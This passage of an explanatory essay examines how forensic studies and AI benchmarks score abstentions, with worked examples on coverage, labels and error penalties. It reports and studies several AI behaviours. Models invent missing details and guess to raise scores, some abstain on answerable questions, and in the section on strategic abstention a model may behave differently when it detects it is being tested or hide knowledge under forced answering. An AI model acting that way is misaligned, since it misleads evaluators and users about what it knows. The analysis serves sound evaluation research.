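The inconclusives look reasonable by the peer standard, since nearly half of the replies were inconclusive. But if CTS had accepted only the most common reply, it would have failed all 272 eliminations, the only correct answers. The committee also worried that consensus scoring could penalise skilled examiners. Scurich and Albright call this moot because there is no empirical way to tell skilled examiners from unskilled ones, but a tester who knows the ground truth can see which examiners are repeatedly right on hard items.

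Peers may also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. One examiner had planned to report an inconclusive but believed the laboratory no longer allowed it, so they reported the nearest definite conclusion. Others assumed that at least one bullet had to match. If enough examiners share a belief like this, the consensus will reflect it. Swofford and colleagues also hold that agreement between examiners after the fact doesn't by itself make a result appropriate. The peer standard is more useful when nearly everyone agrees and is right. On item 4, 275 of 279 examiners reported an elimination, so the three who reported an inconclusive probably missed something visible.

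The own-chance standard requires knowing what the examiners who abstained would have answered, which CTS didn't record. Examiners who reached a conclusion on the harder items were right 63% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. If those who abstained would have done no better, many of them were wise to abstain. Luby and Kadane mention a study by Mattijssen's team that did collect the missing answers. The team made examiners choose between "same source" and "different source" for every pair, and then asked whether they would have reported an inconclusive in casework.

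### Separating hard items from cautious examiners

Luby and Kadane's own method applies the idea behind the peer standard to a whole study instead of to single replies. They calculate r, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between examiners, and count that proportion of inconclusives as failures. For same-source pairs, r is 6.5% for fingerprints and 53% for bullets. Fingerprint examiners mostly abstained on the same prints, whereas differences between firearms examiners contributed about as much variance as differences between bullets.

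An examiner's raw share of inconclusives can mislead when examiners see different items, because someone who happens to receive poorly marked bullets will look cautious. Luby and Kadane therefore also fit a model that educational testers use:

P(examiner reaches a conclusion on item) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ζ)).

Here θ is the examiner's tendency to reach conclusions and ζ is the item's tendency to allow them. An examiner with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of reaching a conclusion on an item with ζ = 1, and a 50% chance on an item with ζ = −1. The variances of θ and ζ then replace the variances of the raw shares. For same-source bullets, this lowers r from 53% to 37% among examiners who made some eliminations from fine marks.

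The ratio r depends on which items the researchers chose. Adding some very clear pairs and some very poor ones would increase the variance between items and lower r, even if the examiners were no more consistent than before. If every examiner abstained on every item, both variances would be zero and r would be undefined.

The method also doesn't distinguish an examiner's caution from a laboratory's rules. Among the examiners who never eliminated a gun on fine marks, r for different-source bullets is 25% by the raw shares and 99.5% by the model, which gives a failure rate of 99.5%. If their laboratories forbade such eliminations, their inconclusives were appropriate in Swofford and colleagues' sense, but the method counts nearly all of them as failures.

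Biedermann objects to describing some inconclusives as "attributable to the items", because an item can only be more or less difficult. In the probability Pr(R | H, D), R is the examiner's report, H is the true source and D is the difficulty of the pair. "Inconclusive" is a possible value of R, but not of H or D. Biedermann's "back door" worry rests on a second objection, that if no single inconclusive can be erroneous, a proportion of the inconclusives in a study can hardly be erroneous either.

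The second objection only partly succeeds. A statistician can attribute a share of inconclusives to examiners, much as epidemiologists can attribute a share of lung cancers to smoking without knowing which patients would otherwise have stayed healthy. But this only identifies what the inconclusives depended on, and calling them failures still requires the value judgement that Biedermann rejects.

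Biedermann's first point also matters for AI tests. The label "unanswerable" is a claim about a question and its evidence, and that claim can be false even if every model abstains.

### Questions labelled unanswerable

Kirichenko and colleagues apply the evidence standard on a large scale. To build AbstentionBench, they shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining is sometimes the right response. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain because the answer is unknown, outdated or subjective, or because the question has a false premise, missing context or unclear intent. For three of the mathematics and science datasets, they took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question, keeping the originals for comparison.

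The paper's main measure is recall, the share of questions warranting abstention on which the model abstains. A model that abstained on everything would have a recall of 100%, so the paper also reports precision, the share of a model's abstentions that are warranted. Precision was generally high.

None of the 20 models abstained reliably on every dataset. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average.

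Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, lowered abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing details, and they sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable problems but generally worse at abstaining. The 24% figure comes from comparing only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with versions that lacked the training. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

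More recent systems also answer when they should abstain. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 750 questions about real, anonymised hospital records. Each system searches a patient's record and returns one of four verdicts: "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One question is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer can be "no" only if the record contains a baseline level of creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) and at least two measurements in the 48 hours. With fewer measurements, a rise could have gone unseen, so the verdict is "lack of data". If the patient was on chronic dialysis, the usual thresholds don't apply and the verdict is "medically ambiguous".

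These are explicit criteria of the kind that Swofford and colleagues call for. But the labels are based on the full criteria, while the system receives only the clinical question, which includes only some of the rules. Some mismatches may therefore reflect rules that the system wasn't given.

Chatrath and colleagues report two error rates. *Over-commitment* is the share of indeterminate cases on which the system answers "yes" or "no". *Over-abstention* is the share of definite cases on which it gives one of the two indeterminate verdicts. The table shows five of the systems.

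| System | Accuracy over four verdicts | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

Across all 16 systems, over-commitment ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. Every system had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all of them abstain too little.

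The rates alone don't establish this, because they have different denominators. The published percentages imply that 150 cases were indeterminate and 600 were definite. Claude Opus 5 therefore answered about 48 of the indeterminate cases and abstained on about 63 of the definite ones. In total it abstained on about 165 cases, more than the 150 that warranted it, so its main problem is abstaining on the wrong cases. GPT-5.5 abstained on about 138, which is too few.

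### When the standards disagree

In one of the clinical cases, the evidence standard and the peer standard give different results. A patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no test of the fluid, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection there. The answer key's verdict is "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence from 78% to 100%. A tester who scored by consensus would have marked the three abstentions wrong. It's hard to give those three systems much credit, though, because their reports met none of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation. Only GPT-5.6 Sol earned credit for mentioning the missing work-up, but it still answered "no".

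The evidence standard can also conflict with the own-chance standard. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents biology questions along with datasets with the evidence removed. In one run, they asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, after deleting the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", giving a correct answer that the data no longer supported.

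If the task was to name the gene, the agent should have answered, since agents running Claude models answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data. But if the task was to report what the dataset shows, the agent should have said that the data were insufficient. The right standard therefore depends on which question is being asked, and the tester needs to make that clear to the system.

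Offering abstention as an answer also helps. Agents said that the data couldn't settle the question in only 35% of the runs with missing evidence, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit that agents earned for unsupported answers fell by more than half, and accuracy on the intact data didn't change.

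### When the label is wrong

When a test labels answerable questions as unanswerable, a model that knows less can score higher. Suppose 100 questions are labelled unanswerable, but ten of them have answers. A model that answers those ten correctly and abstains on the other 90 gets an abstention recall of 90%, while a model that knows none of the answers and abstains on all 100 gets 100%. The tester mistakes the first model's ten correct answers for overconfidence. If an unanswerable question is labelled answerable, the tester counts a warranted abstention as an over-abstention.

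A label can also become wrong over time. For one dataset of current facts, Kirichenko and colleagues label a question unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. That is reasonable for those models, but a model with newer training data may have learned the new answer, and would lose marks for giving it unless someone updated the labels. Deleting the context of a published mathematics problem has a similar weakness, because a model that has memorized the original problem could still give the right answer.

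Clinical labels are also uncertain, in their case because someone has to interpret the evidence. Chatrath and colleagues had three AI models apply the full criteria to each case and took the majority verdict. The models were unanimous on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, and clinicians decided the 11 on which all three differed. In a sample that clinicians checked, the label matched the clinician's verdict in all 46 unanimous cases but in only 18 of the 24 split ones. If the sample is representative, a clinician would dispute about 46 of the 750 labels, or 6%, which is a lot when the top two systems differ by half a percentage point. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases also disagreed with each other on 20% of them.

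In practice, this version of the evidence standard depends partly on votes by AI models. Two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems tested. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-commitment, which may be partly because their votes helped determine the answer key.

The own-chance standard has the same problem, because the tester needs an answer key to estimate how often a system is correct. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied models that translate questions into database queries. Each model wrote 50 queries per question and abstained if too few of them gave the same result. The researchers used questions with known labels to set a cut-off meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions. The labels counted a query as correct if it returned the expected result on one sample database,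 but a wrong query can do that by coincidence. When two human experts judged the answers, the share of wrong answers was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another.

Liu and colleagues also applied a stricter check, testing the queries on several databases per question, but experts judged only about 37% of the answers that failed it to be wrong. Many of the other failures seem to have come from vague questions or mistakes in the benchmark's own reference queries.

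### One question and two models

A label can be correct about the evidence and still be wrong for a particular model. Christoph Schlingensief's occupation is documented, so the question about it is answerable by the evidence standard. Suppose one model names the occupation correctly 95% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the key requires an answer, it penalises the second model for abstaining, although its answer would nearly always have been false. If the key requires an abstention, it penalises the first model for a true statement. The key therefore has to differ between models.

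One way to build such a key is to ask each model the same question many times without letting it abstain, and to count how often it is right. But if the model always gives the same answer, its measured chance of being right is either 0% or 100%, and an abstention is warranted only when the answer would have been false. To meet that standard, a model would have to recognise every one of its mistakes.

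A more realistic key would group questions on which the model is about equally confident and use its accuracy across the group. The result depends on how the questions are grouped. A model might be right on 80% of all questions at a given confidence level, but on only 40% of those about German theatre directors. A tester also has to decide whether to penalize a model for answering when its actual chance of being right was too low to justify an answer but its own estimate was high enough.

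For most tests, the evidence standard works better when the question specifies which evidence to use, as in a clinical audit, and the own-chance standard works better for facts that a model must recall. The own-chance standard needs a cut-off, a minimum chance of being right below which abstaining is warranted. Where to set it depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the benefit of a right one. Peer abstentions are more useful for finding faulty labels than for scoring replies. If most strong models give the same answer to a question labelled unanswerable, someone should check the label, although the models may turn out to be wrong, as in the cirrhosis case.

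## How declining hard questions raises apparent accuracy

A system that abstains whenever it is unlikely to be right will look more accurate than one that answers everything, even if both have the same knowledge. Systems A and B from the first section could be such a pair. Suppose half of the 100 questions are easy and half are hard, and each system would get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. System A answers them all and gets 45 + 15 = 60 right. System B answers only the easy ones and gets 45 out of 50 right. B's accuracy when answering is 90%, compared with 60% for A, only because B skips the hard questions.

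A system that knows less can score higher. Suppose System C would get 80% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right if it answered every question, but it skips the hard ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 80%, 20 points above A's, although A does better on both kinds of question.

### Accuracy against coverage

Suppose System B answers all 50 easy questions and then some of the hard ones, making n questions in total. Its expected accuracy when answering is

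(45 + 0.3 × (n − 50)) / n = 0.3 + 30/n.

| Coverage | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 60% |

A and B are therefore two points on the same curve. Below 50% coverage the curve is flat, because all the easy questions are equally easy. Real questions vary more in difficulty, so a system that is good at picking which ones to answer can usually keep raising its accuracy by answering fewer.

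A system that answers only one question and gets it right has an accuracy when answering of 100%. If it gets easy questions right 90% of the time, it has a 90% chance of a perfect score when it answers one and a 35% chance when it answers ten. Accuracy at low coverage is therefore unreliable as well as inflated.

B's 90% does show that B can tell hard questions from easy ones, since a system that skipped questions at random would stay at about 60% accuracy however many it skipped. But A may have the same ability and not use it.

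### Two cut-offs instead of one

*How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) explains the same effect with signal detection theory. An examiner comparing two cartridge cases perceives some degree of similarity. Pairs from the same gun tend to look more similar than pairs from different guns, but the two distributions overlap. An examiner who has to choose between identification and elimination needs only one cut-off, but adding an "inconclusive" option creates a second. The examiner then identifies pairs above the upper cut-off, eliminates pairs below the lower one and reports the rest as inconclusive.

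In one of Albright's examples, an examiner with a single cut-off midway between the distributions is right 72% of the time. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, moving two cut-offs outwards from the midpoint has the following effect:

| Distance of each cut-off from the midpoint (standard deviations) | Share of pairs given a definite answer | Accuracy of definite answers |
|---|---|---|
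| 0 | 100% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% |
| 1 | 40% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 91% |
| 2 | 8% | 94% |

The examiner is equally good at seeing similarities in every row. Albright calls the apparent improvement an illusion, and describes low error rates that ignore inconclusives as "uninformative products of circular reasoning", because examiners naturally do well on comparisons they find easier. A court can't see an examiner's cut-offs, which may also move over time.

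Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) show this effect among fingerprint experts in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*. They asked 44 experts to rate 24 difficult pairs each, from 1 ("sure different") to 12 ("sure same"). They counted ratings of 1 to 6 as "different" and 7 to 12 as "same", so every rating counted as an answer. The experts were right on 82.7% of the 1,056 comparisons. When the researchers relabelled the 147 least confident ratings, those of 6 or 7, as inconclusive and excluded them, accuracy on the rest rose to 85.7%.

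The experts would also have lost 94 correct answers by abstaining on those 147 comparisons. Their accuracy on these was 64%, which is better than a coin toss but far enough below their usual accuracy that they had good reason to be less confident.

The same data show how an examiner could lower the false-negative rate without recognising any more matches. Suppose the experts had relabelled only their doubtful eliminations, the ratings of 6:

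| | All ratings count as answers | Ratings of 6 become inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source pairs identified | 396 of 515 | 396 of 515 |
| Same-source pairs wrongly eliminated | 119 of 515 (23.1%) | 87 of 515 (16.9%) |
| Different-source pairs correctly eliminated | 477 of 541 (88.2%) | 420 of 541 (77.6%) |

The false-negative rate falls by about a quarter, and the drawback appears only in the last row. Cuellar (2025) warns in *The Neglected Error* that using "inconclusive" in place of "elimination" can lower the false-negative rate this way. Readers often can't check for this. Of the 28 validity studies of firearms comparison that Cuellar reviewed, only 45% reported both false-positive and false-negative rates, or the equivalent pair of success rates.

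### Do examiners abstain more when they know it is a test?

If examiners set their cut-offs further apart in studies than in casework, the published error rates will be too low for casework. Participants usually know that they are in a study. Monson and colleagues explain that participants in the FBI and Ames study had to know, because the law protects research participants.

Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners gave inconclusives in about 20% of casework, according to a 2022 survey, but in more than 50% of comparisons in earlier studies. This is weak evidence that testing makes examiners more cautious. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* acknowledges that its participants were volunteers who may have misjudged or misremembered details of their own work. Studies also often use difficult pairs. In the FBI and Ames study, two-thirds of the bullet pairs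 came from different guns, and examiners are more likely to call such pairs inconclusive.

Since December 2015, the quality division of the Houston Forensic Science Center has been adding mock cases to the firearms section's ordinary work to try to test examiners without their knowledge. The packaging and paperwork are made to look like those of real cases. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the first 51 cases, which 11 examiners handled. Two examiners had to agree on each conclusion.

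They made no false identifications or eliminations, but they reported inconclusive results for 119 of the 386 same-source comparisons (31%) and 106 of the 143 different-source comparisons (74%). Together, that is 43% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Neuman and colleagues report 40.3% because their total also includes 29 items that weren't fit for comparison.

These rates are higher than the 20.5% and 65.5% for the FBI and Ames bullets, even though the Houston examiners generally believed they were doing casework. Examiners can therefore abstain very often without knowing they are being tested. However, the laboratory deliberately chose difficult items, including bullets from Glock pistols, which tend to leave poor marks. Neuman and colleagues caution that the inconclusive rate may not represent casework.

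A comparison within the Houston programme avoids some of these problems. Examiners knew that mock cases existed and sometimes spotted one. The laboratory gave them a gift card for a correct guess and charged them a dollar for a wrong one. In 2025 Scurich, Albright and several Houston staff compared the mock cases that examiners had spotted with those they hadn't. According to Undark, examiners who realised that a case was a test were 43.5% more likely to report an inconclusive result.

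However, the examiners were not randomly assigned to know when they were being tested. Only three of the 11 identified mock samples, and those three may already have been more cautious than their colleagues. The samples they recognized may also have been unusually hard or easy to compare. Max Guyll, who led the cartridge-case study in the second section, told Undark that several issues "prevent drawing firm conclusions from those data", and the journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation into concerns about it. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory and worked on the analysis, thinks something changes when examiners know they are being tested, but accepts that 11 people may not represent the country's roughly 900 examiners. An effect in this direction seems likely, but its size is still unknown.

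### Three rankings from one AI test

The treatment of abstentions matters a great deal in AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

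A grading model sorts the replies into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. Artificial Analysis then publishes three figures:

- **Accuracy** = c / (c + p + i + a). This is overall accuracy.
- **Hallucination rate** = i / (p + i + a). This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that weren't fully correct.
- **Net score**, originally called the Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

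System A would have an accuracy of 60%, a hallucination rate of 100% and a net score of 20. System B would have an accuracy of 45%, a hallucination rate of 9% and a net score of 40. The two systems know the same things, but A does better on accuracy and B does better on the other two measures. B has the higher net score because that measure penalises wrong answers, and B skipped questions that it would have got wrong more often than right.

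The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. A system that answers 100 questions and gets 99 right has a hallucination rate of 100%, since its one error is the only reply that isn't correct. A system that gives ten wrong answers and abstains on the other 90 questions has a rate of 10%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report on the company's tests, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That definition can't be right, because the report gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% of its answers.

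The table combines that model's results with four from Jackson and colleagues. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the same row.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

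Gemini 3 Pro ranks first of the five on accuracy and net score but last on hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest accuracy but also the lowest hallucination rate, and its net score is higher than GPT-5's despite less than half the accuracy. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) said that Anthropic's models led the index because of their low hallucination rates, and that the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models were mainly due to their accuracy.

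The latest results show the same split between accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, put Claude Fable 5.2 first in December 2026 on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). It answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 minus 67), and 21% of its replies weren't correct, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. An earlier version of the page listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model with a low hallucination rate may therefore know a lot or abstain on nearly everything.

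A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy makes up 10% of the total score and the non-hallucination rate 5%. If both rates count without rescaling, a model that answers every question and gets 40% right earns 4 points out of 100 from this test, while a model that always abstains earns 5.

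### Strategy or a cautious default

A system may abstain to improve its score or because it is cautious by default. Its score will be the same in either case if it gives the same replies.

A laboratory rule against ruling out a gun on fine marks alone creates a default of this kind, and Cuellar notes that the examiners' professional association also urges caution. An examiner who follows such a rule will have a lower false-negative rate without trying to lower it. Similarly, a developer might train a model to decline when it is unsure because users dislike invented answers.

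To distinguish strategic abstention from a cautious default, a tester could present the same questions as a test and as ordinary requests, then compare the abstention rates. If a model abstains more often only when it can detect that it is being scored, strategy becomes more likely, though training on test-like questions could also have produced this habit without any strategy. If the rate doesn't change, a cautious default is the simpler explanation, unless the model couldn't distinguish the two settings.

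A system may abstain for reasons other than low confidence, so Fang and colleagues treat abstentions in their medical test as "an observed endpoint, not evidence of calibrated uncertainty". The reason matters less when comparing what two systems know, because the following checks can reveal the effect of skipping questions, intended or not.

### Four checks and what they miss

The simplest check is to report coverage. A reader can then see that B's 90% applies to half the test, but not whether B skipped the hard half. Coverage should also account for questions that got no reply. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) criticises forensic studies for ignoring high rates of missing answers when they calculate error rates. If examiners tend to leave the hardest items blank, ignoring those items has the same effect as excluding them after examiners mark them inconclusive.

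A tester can also compare systems at equal coverage. If A states its confidence in each answer, the tester can score only the 50 answers in which A is most confident. If A's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones perfectly, about 90% of those answers will be right and A will tie with B. If its confidence is unrelated to difficulty, about 60% will be right. The comparison therefore measures both knowledge and the ability to recognise hard questions, so a poor result could reflect a lack of either.

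Which system scores higher can also depend on coverage. Suppose System D would get 70% of both easy and hard questions right. It beats System A at full coverage, 70% to 60%, but loses at 50% coverage, 70% to 90%. Their curves cross at 75% coverage, so a tester should show the whole curve or pick a coverage that suits the intended use.

Robson and colleagues discuss a handwriting study by Bird's team in which professional examiners were right on 73% of trials, wrong on 4% and inconclusive on 23%. Novices were right on 80%, wrong on 12% and inconclusive on 8%. The novices had the higher overall accuracy, but the professionals were more accurate when they gave an answer, by 95% to 87%. If the novices had withdrawn 15 answers per 100 trials, eight of them wrong, they would have matched the professionals in both how often they answered and how accurate those answers were. Bird's team concluded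 that knowing when there is enough information is part of the professionals' expertise. Robson and colleagues doubt this, because telling novices to answer only when extremely confident would probably make them abstain more too. The published totals can't settle the question because they don't show how well the novices could recognise their own mistakes.

Discarding answers works only on the bolder system. To find out how the cautious system would have answered, the tester can rerun the test with abstention forbidden. System B then has to answer the hard questions, gets about 15 of them right, and ties with A at 60%. Albright recommends forced choices and confidence ratings for forensic tests, and argues that examiners can make the comparisons they call inconclusive but "simply choose not to perform them".

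Forced answers can mislead. A system may guess carelessly, and in a two-way comparison about half of its guesses will be right by luck. It may also refuse despite the instruction, or give a wrong answer to hide what it knows. If a question has no answer, every forced answer to it is wrong. Albright acknowledges the objection that a test that doesn't allow inconclusive answers doesn't resemble casework, where examiners can abstain. Robson and colleagues suggest asking two questions, one about which source is more likely and one about whether the evidence is sufficient, so that the test records both the forced answer and the abstention.

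If a rerun isn't possible, a reader can still put bounds on accuracy by treating all abstentions as wrong and then all as right:

C / N ≤ accuracy if forced to answer ≤ (C + U) / N.

For System B the bounds are 45% and 95%. System A's 60% lies between them, so the counts alone don't show which system can answer more questions correctly. The width of the range equals the share of abstentions. For the blind cases in Houston the range is 57% to 100%, so the absence of false identifications and eliminations doesn't establish high accuracy across all the cases.

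The fingerprint data make it possible to check the bounds, because Robson and colleagues know how the experts leaned on the 147 comparisons that they relabelled:

| Treatment of the 147 comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All wrong | 73.8% |
| Half right | 80.7% |
| Experts' actual answers | 82.7% |
| Left out | 85.7% |
| All right | 87.7% |

The true figure lies within the bounds. Leaving the comparisons out overstates the experts' accuracy, while giving half credit understates it, because their doubtful answers were right more often than chance. For open questions about facts, half credit would usually be far too generous.

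Bounds don't show where in the range a model's true accuracy is likely to be. On *The FACTS Leaderboard*, o3 narrowly led GPT-5 on overall accuracy but abstained much less often. The bounds are 57.0% to 58.9% for o3 and 55.7% to 69.0% for GPT-5. The two models would tie if each correctly answered about 11% of the questions it skipped. GPT-5 may well be able to do that, but it presumably skipped the questions it was least sure about, and only a forced-answer run could show how many it would get right.

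## Penalties for wrong answers and the confidence they demand

Whether a system gains or loses by abstaining depends on how many points the test deducts for a wrong answer. Most AI tests deduct none, giving one point for a correct answer and zero for either an error or an abstention.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a system's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever the system has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a system that always guessed would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. It would still rank above a system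 that always said "I don't know" if the two were compared on overall accuracy.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is strictly worse than giving the best available response when right responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, whatever the system believes. They assume that there are finitely many plausible responses, that abstentions always earn 0 and that at least one other response earns 1. The system's probabilities for each response being right therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a positive chance of being right and a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't apply to questions with no answer, where the key accepts an abstention.

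The incentive to guess is stronger in multiple-choice tests. With four options, a system that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average, compared with 50% if it abstains on the rest.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch works, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a plausible made-up answer could outscore an honest "I don't know".

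Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some less prominent tests credit abstention. One includes a question about which of two people seen fleeing a bombing, a Christian and a Muslim, planted the bomb, and the correct answer is "I don't know". One of the four leaderboards is no longer updated. But the survey is good evidence that the best-known scores of the time rewarded guessing.

OpenAI illustrated the problem in September 2025 with the SimpleQA results of two of its own models:

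| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

Per 100 questions, the older model, o4-mini, gives 2 more correct answers than GPT-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones, so it ranks higher on accuracy alone. A penalty of even 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison and got 16.0% correct and 20.8% wrong for GPT-5-thinking-mini, against 20.6% and 76.8% for o4-mini. With those results, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.08 points to reverse the ranking.

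Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose models partly by their accuracy scores, so accuracy-based leaderboards help hallucination persist. Their proof shows that guessing earns a higher expected score than abstaining, but not how much this has influenced the models. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions, even though most leaderboards would have given it no credit for abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also wants benchmarks to change, but accepts that several developers have improved abstention through training without waiting for new benchmarks.

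### How confident a system should be before answering

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. Answering earns 1 with probability p and −L with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining still earns 0. Answering is therefore better when p(1 + L) > L, which means

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The last column below shows the expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being correct.

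| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Expected score at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

An early version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly pairs the 75% confidence threshold with a penalty of 2, which gives a threshold of 67%.

A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions instead. If an error scores 0 and an abstention scores t points, answering scores p on average and is better when p > t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this rule into the penalty rule. A correct answer still scores 1, an abstention now scores 0, and an error scores −t/(1 − t), which is −L. For example, awarding 0.75 points for an abstention is equivalent to deducting 3 points for an error. The same conversion applies to every question, so both rules rank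 systems in the same order.

Ravikumar gives a formula for any three rewards, as long as a correct answer earns the most and an error earns no more than an abstention:

t = (abstention reward − error reward) / (correct reward − error reward).

A test that gives 4 points for a correct answer, 1 for a blank and 0 for an error therefore has a threshold t of 25%. Sets of rewards with the same threshold rank systems identically, so choosing the rewards amounts to choosing t.

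The rule predates language models by decades. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in modern terms. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should reject when its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the same threshold, with c = 1 − t.

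Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the best system rejects at each threshold. For example, if System B lowered its threshold to just below 30%, it would answer the 50 hard questions it now skips and get about 35 wrong. Its errors would rise from 5 to 40, the same number as A's. We could predict this without marking the new answers, but only because we know that B's chance of being right on them is 30%.

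A system with inaccurate confidence can follow the rule and still lose points on average. Suppose a system assigns its answers a 90% chance of being right, but the real figure is 60%. With L = 3, its expected score per answer would be 0.6 points if the 90% were accurate, but it loses 0.6 points on average.

### The penalty at which Systems A and B tie

System A gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, so it scores 60 − 40L. System B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, so it scores 45 − 5L. They tie when 15 = 35L, or L = 3/7. The confidence threshold is then 30%, which is the chance of success on the hard questions. Skipping those questions lowers B's score if the penalty is below 3/7 and raises it if the penalty is above 3/7.

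| Error penalty L | Threshold t | System A | System B | Always-abstain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| 3/7 | 30% | 42.9 | 42.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 30 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | 0 | 0 |

If one system has more correct answers than another but also more wrong ones, the two tie when the penalty L equals the extra correct answers divided by the extra wrong ones. If it has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, it scores higher whatever the penalty. On SimpleQA, for example, Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, while Claude 3 Opus got 23.5% right and 36.9% wrong, so Sonnet scores higher at any penalty.

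### What school exams penalise

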